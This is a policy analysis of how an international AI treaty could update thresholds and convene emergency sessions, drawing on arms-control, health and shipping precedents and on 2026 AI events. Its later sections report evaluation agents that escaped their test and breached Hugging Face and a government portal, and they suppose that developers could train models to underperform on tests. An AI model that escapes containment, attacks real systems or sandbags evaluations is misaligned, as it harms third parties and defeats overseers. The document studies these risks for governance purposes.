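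Repetition is easy to see in the NPT review process. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) complains that delegations read nearly identical statements year after year, often twice at the same meeting. It proposes dropping the general debate and cutting preparatory sessions from two weeks to one. Many participants in the Wilton Park discussion also found the process highly redundant. The twelve states that submitted recommendations in March 2026 described them as largely based on earlier working papers. Reusing papers saves effort, but it also suggests that states keep resubmitting the same proposals without reaching a decision on them.

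There is even less evidence of lost political attention, and much less than there is of political deadlock. Elbahtimy saw widespread indifference in 2026 among governments that normally support the NPT, but he attributes it to the weakened draft, and the conference meets only every few years. Yearly AI reviews might cause fatigue, particularly in small foreign ministries, but nobody could predict from this evidence how frequent reviews would have to be to cause it.

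### Export-control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement revises its rules almost every year. Its 42 members coordinate export controls on weapons and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They decide by consensus, as the NPT's parties do. At a meeting in Vienna on 3–4 December 2025, they updated their control lists, partly to take account of technological change (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). The new lists appeared the next day (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025).

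Specialists prepare most of the content. A standing Experts Group has its own chair, licensing and enforcement officers meet separately, and experts compare lists with two other export-control groups, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement (2024). These specialists can discuss whether a machine is precise enough to justify control even if their governments disagree about who caused a war. Because the Arrangement is also not a treaty, its members apply changes through national export laws, and no parliament has to ratify each new list.

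The EU's procedure shows roughly how much delay remains. The European Commission adopted its yearly update in September 2026. The update incorporated decisions that Wassenaar and two similar groups had taken in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. Parliament and the member states' governments then had two months to object. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026 (National Law Review, *EU export control list update*, 2026), eleven and a half months after the Vienna meeting. The experts' work before that meeting adds to this delay.

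The lists contain the kind of numbers an AI treaty might use. The EU controls chips with a Total Processing Performance, a measure of peak computing power, of at least 6,000. The 2026 update added chips that are designed for data centres and score between 1,600 and 6,000, if their performance density is at least 5.92. Density is this score divided by the chip's relevant area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a score of 3,200 and an area of 500 square millimetres has a density of 6.4 and now needs a licence. The same chip with an area of 600 would have a density of 5.3, and the new rule would not cover it. The update also relaxed several thresholds for industrial goods, so yearly review can remove controls that have become too broad as well as add new ones.

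Politics has affected updates to the Wassenaar lists despite their narrow subject matter. The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) reports that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since invading Ukraine in 2022. SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, describes a partial blockage, in which members still made incremental updates but could not agree on several additions. The December 2025 revision supports SIPRI's account. Russia's vetoes still mattered a great deal because the blocked items included technologies such as quantum computing and advanced chips.

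Other members found a way around the veto, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) describes. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed continuing without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024). The EU's member states instead committed to controlling the blocked items, and the EU added them to its own list in 2025. EU governments reported a second group of commitments on 15 April 2026, and those controls took effect seven months later.

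This was fast, but it produced different rules in different countries, a result Akin describes as fragmented. Exporters have to check several lists, and a buyer who is refused a product in one country may be able to get it in another that has not adopted the same control.

### Which decisions suit yearly review

Yearly review works best for decisions that specialists can prepare and governments can apply without ratification. In an AI treaty, these would include the level of a compute threshold, the tests used to measure a capability and the technical definition of a restricted chip. Decisions about which countries must accept limits, what inspectors may see and how to punish a violation are poorly suited to yearly review. They are closer to the disputes that prevented consensus at the NPT conferences, and reopening them every year would give governments more chances to block agreement without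 making it easier to reach.

The same treaty can have both kinds of process. The Zangger Committee, a group of supplier countries, maintains a list of nuclear equipment and materials that puts the NPT's export rules into practice. It published a consolidated version of the list in November 2025, between a failed NPT preparatory session and a failed NPT review conference, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter.

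But reviewing a compute threshold as often as export controls are updated would be only just fast enough. With a 12-month lag and a tenfold margin, a yearly review leaves one month to spare if efficiency grows threefold a year, and comes too late if it grows sixfold.

A compute threshold could also become as contentious as the blocked chip controls, because a small change would decide which companies' models the treaty covers. The EU could go ahead with the chip controls without Russia because it and its partners make much of the equipment they wanted to control. If the United States or China blocked a lower AI threshold, the remaining parties could still adopt it, but it would not bind the companies that build most of the leading models.

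## Calling an extraordinary session

An extraordinary session shortens the wait when a new training method appears just after a scheduled review. If convening one takes C months, the treaty is exposed for C + L months after a sudden jump in capability, instead of up to T + L, where T is the review interval and L is the change lag.

With yearly reviews and a 12-month change lag, the exposure could last 24 months. A session that opened within a month of the jump would cut it to 13. With a six-month lag, the same session would cut it from 18 months to seven. Early meetings therefore remove a larger share of the exposure when the parties can carry out their decisions quickly. They add little when growth is steady, because the parties can predict when a rule will become outdated and schedule a review in time.

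### The rules for convening

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has some of the faster rules for calling a special session. Under Article VIII, the full conference can decide to hold one, the 41-member Executive Council can request one, and any member can request one if one third of the members support it. The session must open within 30 days of the request unless the request names another date. If delegates can't reach consensus on a matter of substance, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours to look for agreement. After that, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

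The process for nuclear power plants is slower. Under Article 23 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (IAEA, 1994), a party that wants an extraordinary meeting needs the support of a majority, and the meeting must take place within six months. The parties must agree by consensus on a public summary of what they discussed and concluded. They can also consider amendments, but only if they received the proposed text at least 90 days before the meeting.

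Under its 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution, the UN General Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request. Nine of the Security Council's 15 members can make the request, and no permanent member can veto it. A majority of UN members can also request a session. The Assembly can only recommend action.

Under the International Health Regulations, which set binding rules on disease outbreaks, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is a public health emergency of international concern. The director-general selects and convenes a committee of experts and takes its advice before deciding. Neither convening the committee nor making the decision requires the support of a group of governments.

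| Regime | Who may call a session | Support needed | Time limit for meeting | What the session may decide | When the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | The conference, the Executive Council or any member | One third of members, if a member asks | 30 days from the request, unless it names another date | Any matter within the treaty's scope, by two-thirds if consensus fails | Instructions to staff: at once. Amendments: after a separate conference and ratification |
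| Convention on Nuclear Safety | The parties at a meeting, or any party in writing | A majority | Six months for a written request | A summary report by consensus; amendments with 90 days' notice | Report: at once, without legal force. Amendments: after ratification by three-quarters of the parties |
| UN emergency special session | Security Council or UN members | Nine of 15 Council members, or a majority of UN members | 24 hours | Recommendations, by two-thirds on important questions | At once, without legal force |
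| International Health Regulations | WHO director-general | None | None | Advice on whether an emergency exists and on temporary recommendations | When the director-general acts; recommendations do not bind and lapse after three months unless extended |

The CWC's rule is close to common practice. A study of the draft CWC by the IAI, an Italian international affairs institute, found that the draft's provision on special sessions reflected the main trends in other treaties. The draft allowed 30 to 45 days.

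### Chemical weapons, June 2018

The 2018 chemical weapons session followed a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March and an attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the CWC, could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon but not who had used it. A joint investigation with the UN could name those responsible in Syria until its mandate ended in 2017. In the *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW special conference of the states parties*, Britain asked the members to fill that gap.

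Eleven countries requested the session, and more than the required 64 supported the request, according to the OPCW (2018). The Executive Council took up the request on 4 June, and the session opened on 26 June. SIPRI reports that Britain submitted a revised draft, supported by 30 other countries, four days before the opening. Opponents proposed five amendments, which all failed, and Burundi submitted a competing draft. On 27 June the conference adopted the British text, OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018), by 82 votes to 24.

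The members reached the decision 23 days after the Council's meeting and 115 days after the Salisbury attack. Carrying it out took much longer. The OPCW's director-general reported on options for further work in November 2018, and a new investigation team published its first findings in April 2020, blaming the Syrian air force for three attacks in 2017. The team's report on Douma, one of the attacks that had prompted the session, did not appear until January 2023.

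### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

A scheduled review meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety opened in Vienna less than four weeks after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, so the parties did not need to request a meeting. There they agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting from 27 to 31 August 2012, more than seventeen months after the accident. A written request with majority support would have required a meeting within six months.

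They had some reason to wait. Engineers were still trying to bring the reactors under control in April 2011, and governments used the following year to examine their own plants and report on them. The August 2012 meeting revised the guidance for national reports and reviews and created a working group to propose ways of making the treaty more effective, but it did not change the treaty's text.

Switzerland later proposed an amendment that would have required new plants to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the site. Existing plants would have had to move towards the same standard where they could. The parties couldn't agree on it at their 2014 review meeting and sent it to a diplomatic conference, which met on 9 February 2015. The conference adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead of the amendment. The declaration contains similar principles but is not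 legally binding.

The result came three years and eleven months after the accident. An earlier extraordinary meeting could have saved up to eleven months, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over whether to impose costly new duties on plant operators. Even if the conference had adopted the amendment, three-quarters of the parties would still have had to ratify it.

### The new coronavirus, January 2020

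WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on 31 December 2019. Its emergency committee first met 22 days later, on 22 January 2020, and continued the next day. The members were divided, and some thought it too early to declare an emergency, partly because the regulations offered no intermediate level of alert. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited until the committee met again on 30 January and declared an emergency that day.

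The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the episode for WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the first meeting. On that view, the committee's hesitation delayed the declaration by eight days. The panel was more critical of the many governments that waited through February to see how the disease would spread, even though the declaration was the highest alert the regulations then allowed. WHO had convened the committee and made its decision within a month, but it had no power to make governments act.

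### Shipping emissions, October 2025

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, used an extraordinary session to save time on a planned rule. In April 2025 its Marine Environment Protection Committee approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed the limits. To become binding, the framework had to be added to MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships. Amendments must circulate for six months before adoption, and the committee's next regular meeting was a year away.

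The IMO's *Provisional Agenda* (2025), issued on 16 April, scheduled the session to open on 14 October. The longest documents were due 13 weeks before it, shorter ones nine weeks before, and comments on them seven weeks before. Governments therefore had more time to prepare than they usually have in an emergency.

A drafting group finished a complete text during the session, with two options for bringing it into force, but the committee never got as far as choosing between them. The *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry, describes both options. Under tacit acceptance, the rules would take effect unless one third of the parties, or parties with half the world's shipping tonnage, objected. Under explicit acceptance, they would take effect only after two thirds of the parties, with half the tonnage, declared their agreement.

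Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the session for a year, and the committee agreed by 57 votes to 49, according to Bureau Veritas, a company that certifies ships. Argus Media's *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reports that some of the 57 had voted for the framework in April. *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved* (Mishra, 2025) cites media reports that the United States and other opponents argued the charge could work as a carbon tax and raise shipping costs by more than 10%. Adjournment let governments with doubts delay the framework without voting against it.

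It also delayed an unrelated rule by more than six months. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* notes that the same agenda included a proposal for tighter limits on air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic. inforMARE's *The vote on the IMO's Net-Zero Framework is postponed again* (2026) reports that the committee adopted those limits at its next regular meeting, which ended on 1 May 2026.

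The additional year did not produce agreement on the framework. Nearly 1,400 people registered for five days of talks in late November 2026, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). The talks ended without a common text. Several delegations now argued that mandatory payments did not belong in this part of MARPOL. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) describes this objection as a new obstacle. On 30 November the committee gave the day it had reserved for resuming the extraordinary session to more negotiation.

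On 4 December governments postponed adoption again, to October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. They also approved a weaker outline as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the outline replaces two sets of emission targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified later date. Companies could also invest in cleaner shipping, and might earn a return, instead of paying into a common fund.

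Reopening the text also restarted the procedure. Before the decision, the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, had warned that substantial changes would delay adoption by months, according to Il Nautilus' *Regole globali sul carbonio nel trasporto marittimo* (2026). If governments choose the weaker version, they must approve it in April 2027 before they can adopt it in October.

PortNews expects the rules to enter into force 16 months after adoption. Adoption in October 2025 would have brought them into force in early 2027, and adoption in October 2027 would delay that to early 2029. The extraordinary session was meant to bring the vote forward by about six months, but the vote is now at least two years behind that plan.

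### Where each case lost time

A meeting can open long before it decides anything. Convening time in the table runs from the event that led to the meeting. For shipping, which had no sudden event, it runs from the approval of the draft in April 2025.

| Case | Time to convene | Time from opening to decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safety | 17 months | 29 months | Declaration without legal force |
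| Chemical weapons | 114 days after Salisbury | 1 day | New task for the treaty's staff |
| New coronavirus | 22 days | 8 days | Emergency declaration and recommendations |
| Shipping emissions | 6 months | No decision after nearly 14 months | Further talks in 2027 |

In the chemical weapons case, almost all of the delay before the decision came from convening the session. Governments that wanted one had to gather support for it, but once it opened, they had a two-thirds majority for their proposal. A faster way to call a meeting would have helped them. In the shipping case, members had fixed the date months in advance, and the obstacle was a dispute over money that continued after the session opened.

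After Fukushima the parties lost time at both stages. At the first, their convening rules would have allowed a meeting within six months of a written request, but they chose a much later date. At the second, most of the delay came from trying to change the treaty's text. WHO was quick at both stages, but convening still took 22 of the 30 days, which is a long time in an epidemic.

A 30-day limit like the CWC's would remove most of the wait between an AI treaty's yearly reviews. But if the parties then took two years to agree on a lower compute threshold, as the shipping talks suggest they might, starting eleven months sooner would not keep the threshold up to date at any of the faster growth rates.

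### Why recommendations come sooner than duties

A government can ignore a recommendation it dislikes, so it has less reason to fight over the wording. It may need to consult companies and its parliament before accepting a binding duty. The General Assembly's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 shows how fast states can move when the result is not binding. The Security Council called an emergency special session of the Assembly on 27 February, and the session opened the next day. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

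The number of people who must agree also matters. At WHO one official made the final choice, while the shipping framework needed the agreement of two-thirds of the parties voting. A declaration is also easier to correct than a shipping rule. The director-general can end a declaration if the emergency turns out to be mild, but shipowners who have ordered different vessels because of a new rule cannot easily undo the expense.

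The 2018 chemical weapons decision fell between a recommendation and an amendment. It had practical force because the conference used its existing power to give the organisation's staff a new task. It placed no new ban on the members, so no parliament had to ratify it. Similarly, if an AI treaty already gave inspectors access, its parties could, within weeks of a breakthrough, instruct them to test a model or examine a new training technique. Lowering a compute threshold would take longer unless the original treaty let a session do this without ratification.

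Binding agreements can take effect within months. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, governments drafted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which required states to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members adopted it at a special session from 24 to 26 September. It entered into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion.

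Three features made that possible. The treaty needed the consent of only three states, and three consented on the day it opened for signature. It bound only the states that joined. It required them to share information, which costs much less than rebuilding a reactor. The parties to an AI treaty could probably agree about as quickly on a new duty to report accidents. Chernobyl is much weaker evidence that they could quickly agree on limits for their leading companies.

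### Objections to extraordinary sessions

Russia condemned the 2018 decision, arguing in *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (Russian Embassy in Nepal, 2018) that it made the OPCW political and deepened its divisions. A crisis does encourage governments to take sides, and a two-thirds vote leaves a losing side that may refuse to cooperate. Syria, for example, did not accept the new investigation team.

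The dispute over responsibility for chemical attacks was older than the extraordinary session, and waiting for a regular meeting would not have settled it. The majority held after the immediate crisis had passed. In November 2018 the members rejected attempts by Russia, China, Iran and Syria to reverse the session's decision and adopted the budget by 99 votes to 27, according to a British government statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2018). Members of an AI treaty would have less room to outvote the United States or China, because either might leave.

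Governments can also call sessions for poor reasons. In April 2002 the United States used one to remove the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. Requiring support from one third of the members did not prevent this, because enough governments were willing to give it.

A hurried meeting may also produce a badly prepared decision. Four days was little time to study the revised British draft in 2018, and a small delegation would also have struggled to assess five amendments. Long preparation does not guarantee success either. Delegates to the shipping session had six months' notice, a full draft and strict deadlines. They then took another year, and opponents used it to reopen points that governments had already settled. In an objection attached to the new outline and quoted by Carbon Brief, Tonga described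 the paper as "simply delaying the major fights til the next session".

Preparation matters most when the parties do not yet understand what happened. A meeting three weeks after Fukushima could have asked for urgent checks of backup power at other plants, but it could not have written sound design standards. Similarly, if an AI model unexpectedly acquired a dangerous skill and nobody yet knew which part of its training caused it, the parties could meet at once to order tests or agree on temporary precautions, and leave lasting rules to a later meeting.

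Frequent extraordinary sessions could exhaust delegations and make real emergencies harder to recognise, but governments have called few so far. The 2018 session was the first that a CWC member had requested since 2002, according to the British statement in Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018). The General Assembly opened only eleven emergency special sessions between 1956 and 2022, although it resumed some many times. Money would not be much of an obstacle, since a two-day session would cost roughly $350,000 at the NPT's average of about $174,000 per meeting day.

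That record may be a poor guide to AI, because striking AI results could appear several times a year, more often than new chemical weapons do. Requiring support from one third of the parties would filter out many weak requests, but it would protect a small treaty less than a large one. If only nine governments had joined, three like-minded ones could call a session.

So far, governments have tended to call special sessions too late rather than too often. Attackers killed a man with a nerve agent at an airport in Malaysia in February 2017, but CWC members did not hold a special session until sixteen months later, after the attack in Salisbury. Calling a session can amount to accusing another state, and it obliges the caller to propose something. A government may also fear losing the vote, or may not want others to examine its own conduct. Under an AI treaty, the state whose company had trained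 a dangerous model might know the most about the danger and be the least willing to discuss it.

Giving the power to an official means that no government has to accuse another, but officials hesitate too. Guinea reported an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and WHO's emergency committee did not meet until August. A treaty could instead require a meeting whenever a defined event occurred, even if no one asked for it. That would take the decision away from governments and officials, but only if the event was defined clearly enough that they could not argue about whether it had happened.

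## Choosing the events that would convene an AI treaty's parties

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks UN members to explore creating an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but leaves the details of this trigger open. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the call at UN headquarters in New York on 21 September 2026. The governments that signed it also want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

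The 22 people who signed at the launch were the president of the European Commission and 21 leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries, including two from Finland. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so the signatories could not by themselves oblige most frontier developers to report anything.

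France then gathered its own group. On 9 November six states and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris, and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the earlier Call as part of its groundwork. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, but not Google or Meta. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised faster warnings about serious incidents and a common way of evaluating models, but did not agree on any shared limit on risk.

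The Call for Control does not name a capability, test or score that would serve as a threshold. It also does not say who would declare that a model had crossed one, or what states could decide once they met. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency's inspectors can weigh nuclear material, but there is no agreed unit for measuring dangerous AI capability.

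At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the EU and 27 countries, including the United States, promised to work out together the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, according to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*. The UK's AISI and the OECD later brought experts together at the AI Action Summit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of their discussion, notes that even the names for the different kinds of threshold have no universally accepted definition.

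Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks the signatories are pursuing the wrong remedy. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, and companies would carry on undisturbed. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against breaking into computers. Enforcement could restrain companies sooner than a treaty would, but it would not bring governments together when a model built in one country endangers another.

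### Four kinds of trigger

The signatories had a capability threshold in mind. The parties to a treaty would choose a test in advance, such as a simulated attack on a company's network, and a result that would oblige them to meet. A government institute could certify that result within days or weeks of receiving a model. However, a developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the institute can't test the model until it receives it.

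Testers can also overlook a skill if they give a model poor tools or too few attempts. If a model completes a simulated attack in 30% of attempts, a single attempt will probably fail, but ten attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. If the treaty required five successes in ten, the same model would reach the threshold only 15% of the time. Governments that disliked the result could dispute the number of attempts or the harness, which made a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that wanted to avoid a session could train its model to do badly on the named test.

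A serious incident could convene the parties without any test, but only after the damage was done. The treaty could list events such as unauthorised access to a computer system, deaths, or a developer's loss of control over a model. A victim or developer could report one within hours, but victims may not notice an intrusion, or may keep quiet to protect their reputation. The cause can also be unclear. An attack by AI agents may look like one by human criminals until someone checks the developer's records, and a government could blame a malfunctioning model for an attack that its own hackers carried out.

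The amount of computation used in training gives the earliest warning. Inspectors or chip-based monitors would estimate the number of operations from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. At 40% of their rated speed, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. If the treaty allowed 30 days to convene a session, this training run would finish before delegates met, so the developer would have to declare it before starting.

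A developer could hide a large run by dividing it among several data centres, or by reporting two stages of 6 × 10²⁵ operations as separate models. Even honest reports can mislead, because a fixed compute trigger would go out of date just as a compute threshold would. The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes compute thresholds with a procedure for lowering them. The trigger would then need updating, like the rules it is meant to keep current.

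The parties could instead meet when a scientific panel finds that the risk has changed. Experts can weigh evidence that no single test measures, such as several near misses at different companies. The UN already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its first report informed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The panel has no power to convene the parties to a treaty.

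A panel may take months to reach a conclusion and can miss dangers in models its members have never seen. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that when the UN panel published a brief on 21 September about loss of human control, Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with it. A panel that depends on voluntary help may learn least from the companies that have the most to hide. Governments could also influence its findings through appointments, or by pressing for wording that stops just short of the trigger.

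| Trigger | What the parties would measure | Who could certify it | Likely speed | Main ways it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Success on a named test | Government testing institute or accredited evaluator | Days or weeks after access | Untested internal models; weak testing; models trained to underperform |
| Serious incident | Harm, intrusion or loss of control | Victim, developer or government | Hours to weeks | Concealment; doubt about the cause; comes after the damage |
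| Compute or hardware measure | Operations used or planned, or chips installed | Inspectors or monitoring devices | Before or during training | Divided runs; secret sites; better algorithms |
| Scientific finding | Experts' judgment of the overall evidence | Panel of scientists | Weeks to months | Limited access; disagreement; political appointments |

### Testing the triggers on 2026

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack on a computer network. A capability threshold would have convened the parties that month on the basis of AISI's report, if they had agreed beforehand to use that simulation and to accept a single success as enough. An incident trigger would not have convened them, because nobody attacked a real system. The danger also predated the announcement, since METR had evaluated an early version of the model in March.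 If developers had been required to declare large training runs, the parties might have had notice earlier still, but they would have learned only that Anthropic was training a large model.

The breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was a clearer case for an incident trigger. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that agents it had been running in a cyber evaluation were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). An independent investigation that METR published on 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

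If the treaty had copied the Chemical Weapons Convention's 30-day limit, the choice of certifier would have changed the deadline for the session by more than a month. If OpenAI's finding had been enough, the parties would have met by 19 August. They would have known that the agents were probably responsible, but they would not have had METR's account, which came a week later. If they had waited for independent confirmation, the deadline would have been 25 September, over ten weeks after the attack.

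Other triggers would have worked less well. A capability test can show that agents can break into systems without showing that they will leave the test environment to do so. A compute measure would not have revealed how well OpenAI had isolated the agents. The UN panel's brief on loss of control came ten weeks after the attack ended, and it would have counted as a finding that required a meeting only under a broad definition.

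OpenAI's account also mattered because the company had access to the evidence. Hugging Face had already made the attack public, which gave OpenAI a reason to check its own systems. If Hugging Face had said nothing, the treaty would have depended on OpenAI to notice the breach and report itself.

OpenAI's designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework, raises a different problem, because the company defined the threshold, judged the model and announced the result. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) reports that the company said on 7 August it could not rule out Astra reaching that level. OpenAI confirmed the designation on 1 September, as its *Path to Astra* (2026) records, and began a limited release two days later.

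Under a 30-day limit, a session called in response to the August warning could have opened as late as 6 September, three days after the release began, and one called in response to the designation could have opened as late as 1 October. The trigger would have had to fire by 4 August to guarantee a meeting before release, but OpenAI had not yet said anything publicly by then. The parties would have needed either to convene much faster or to have a rule that delayed release until they had met.

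Waiting for an outside certifier would have taken longer. AISI tested Astra before its release but did not publish its results until 28 September. It might have informed governments privately sooner, and a treaty could require that. Relying on the company's label has two drawbacks. OpenAI can revise the definition of Critical, and convening governments whenever a company admits to having a dangerous model gives companies a reason not to admit it. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers without a treaty, so the most obvious precaution might already have been in place when the parties met.

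| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Trigger most likely to fire | On whose word | Last day to open under a 30-day limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's simulated network attack | By April | April | Capability threshold | AISI | In May |
| Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | Serious incident | OpenAI, on 20 July | 19 August |
| Astra's Critical designation | 1 September, after a warning on 7 August | The same days | Capability threshold | OpenAI | 6 September from the warning; 1 October from the designation |

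### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but have not publicly defined what counts as one. Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the two sides left chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The American proposal concerned incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, 2026, *Bessent*). Less than a week later, Trump and Xi agreed at their Washington summit to set up a channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, which gives both governments' accounts).

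In a November speech, Bessent described the plan more exactly, saying that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). In mid-November, however, VOA (2026), citing Reuters, said that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two countries still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

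Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the text would define an incident as a stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI, or a market crash. He also asked who would answer at each end of the planned channel. The wording matters because Washington could have treated the breach of Hugging Face, in which one American company's agents attacked another American company, as a domestic matter. When OpenAI's agents entered an Australian government data portal, Australia had the most reason to want a warning but was outside the channel.

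Making each country responsible for reporting incidents involving its own models works best when developers run the models on their own computers. If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack American hospitals, the developer might not know. The United States would discover the attack first, but China would have to report it.

The Shenzhen summit on 19 November did not visibly settle these questions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Reuters' report on Bessent's interview about the summit's results, carried by AsiaOne, does not mention the incident channel. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit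 in Miami in mid-December.

Even a working channel would not convene the treaty's parties, because its immediate purpose is to stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted by The Straits Times, pointed out that it is unclear how either government would reassure the other in such a case. A quick, private message is more useful for that than a conference. A treaty could still build on the channel by counting the deadline for an extraordinary session from the day one party receives a notification, which would at least give everyone an undisputed date.

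### False alarms and missed events

If the threshold for convening the parties is low enough to catch most dangerous models, governments will also meet over harmless ones. Suppose evaluators test 100 new models in a year, and five are dangerous enough to justify a session. A low threshold that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the others would lead to four justified sessions and 19 unnecessary ones. A high threshold that catches 40% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 2% of the others would lead to two justified sessions and about two unnecessary ones.

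| Rule | Justified sessions | Unnecessary sessions | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 4 | 19 | 1 |
| High threshold | 2 | About 2 | 3 |
| Low threshold with expert check | 3.6 | About 2 | 1.4 |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds two justified sessions and 17 unnecessary ones. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if an early meeting about a real danger is worth more than 8.5 times the cost of an unnecessary session. At roughly $350,000 for a two-day session, the early meeting would have to be worth more than about $3 million, which is small compared with the possible harm from a major cyberattack.

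Besides the financial cost, frequent sessions would tire delegates. With 23 sessions a year, they would meet about every 16 days, and few foreign ministries could keep that up.

The last row of the table shows a way to reduce the load. Crossing the low threshold first alerts a small group of experts, who decide whether to convene the parties. If they confirm 90% of the real dangers and 10% of the false alarms, the parties meet five or six times a year, and most of those sessions are justified. This works only if the experts have evidence that the original test did not provide, because repeating the test would probably reproduce its mistakes.

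A treaty could also combine triggers. Suppose a capability test and a system of incident reports each identify 60% of dangers and raise a false alarm for 5% of harmless models, independently of one another. If either one were enough to convene a session, the parties would learn of 84% of the dangers, with false alarms for just under 10% of harmless models. If both were required, false alarms would fall to 0.25%, but the parties would learn of only 36% of the dangers. They would also have to wait for an incident before acting on a test result, which defeats the purpose of testing early.

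None of these percentages is based on experience, because no institution has yet used such a trigger. *AI risk thresholds*, from the European think tank CFG, argues that reasonable but imperfect thresholds would protect the public better than waiting for certainty. This argument is more persuasive for a trigger than for a ban, because holding an unnecessary meeting does less harm than blocking a useful model. The parties could therefore start with a low threshold and an expert check, and adjust both after counting the false alarms.

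The check takes time, which matters more for some events than others. A week of expert review after OpenAI's finding of 20 July would have done little harm, because the attack was over and the parties needed to understand it. A week of review after the Astra warning would have taken up about a quarter of the 27 days before release.

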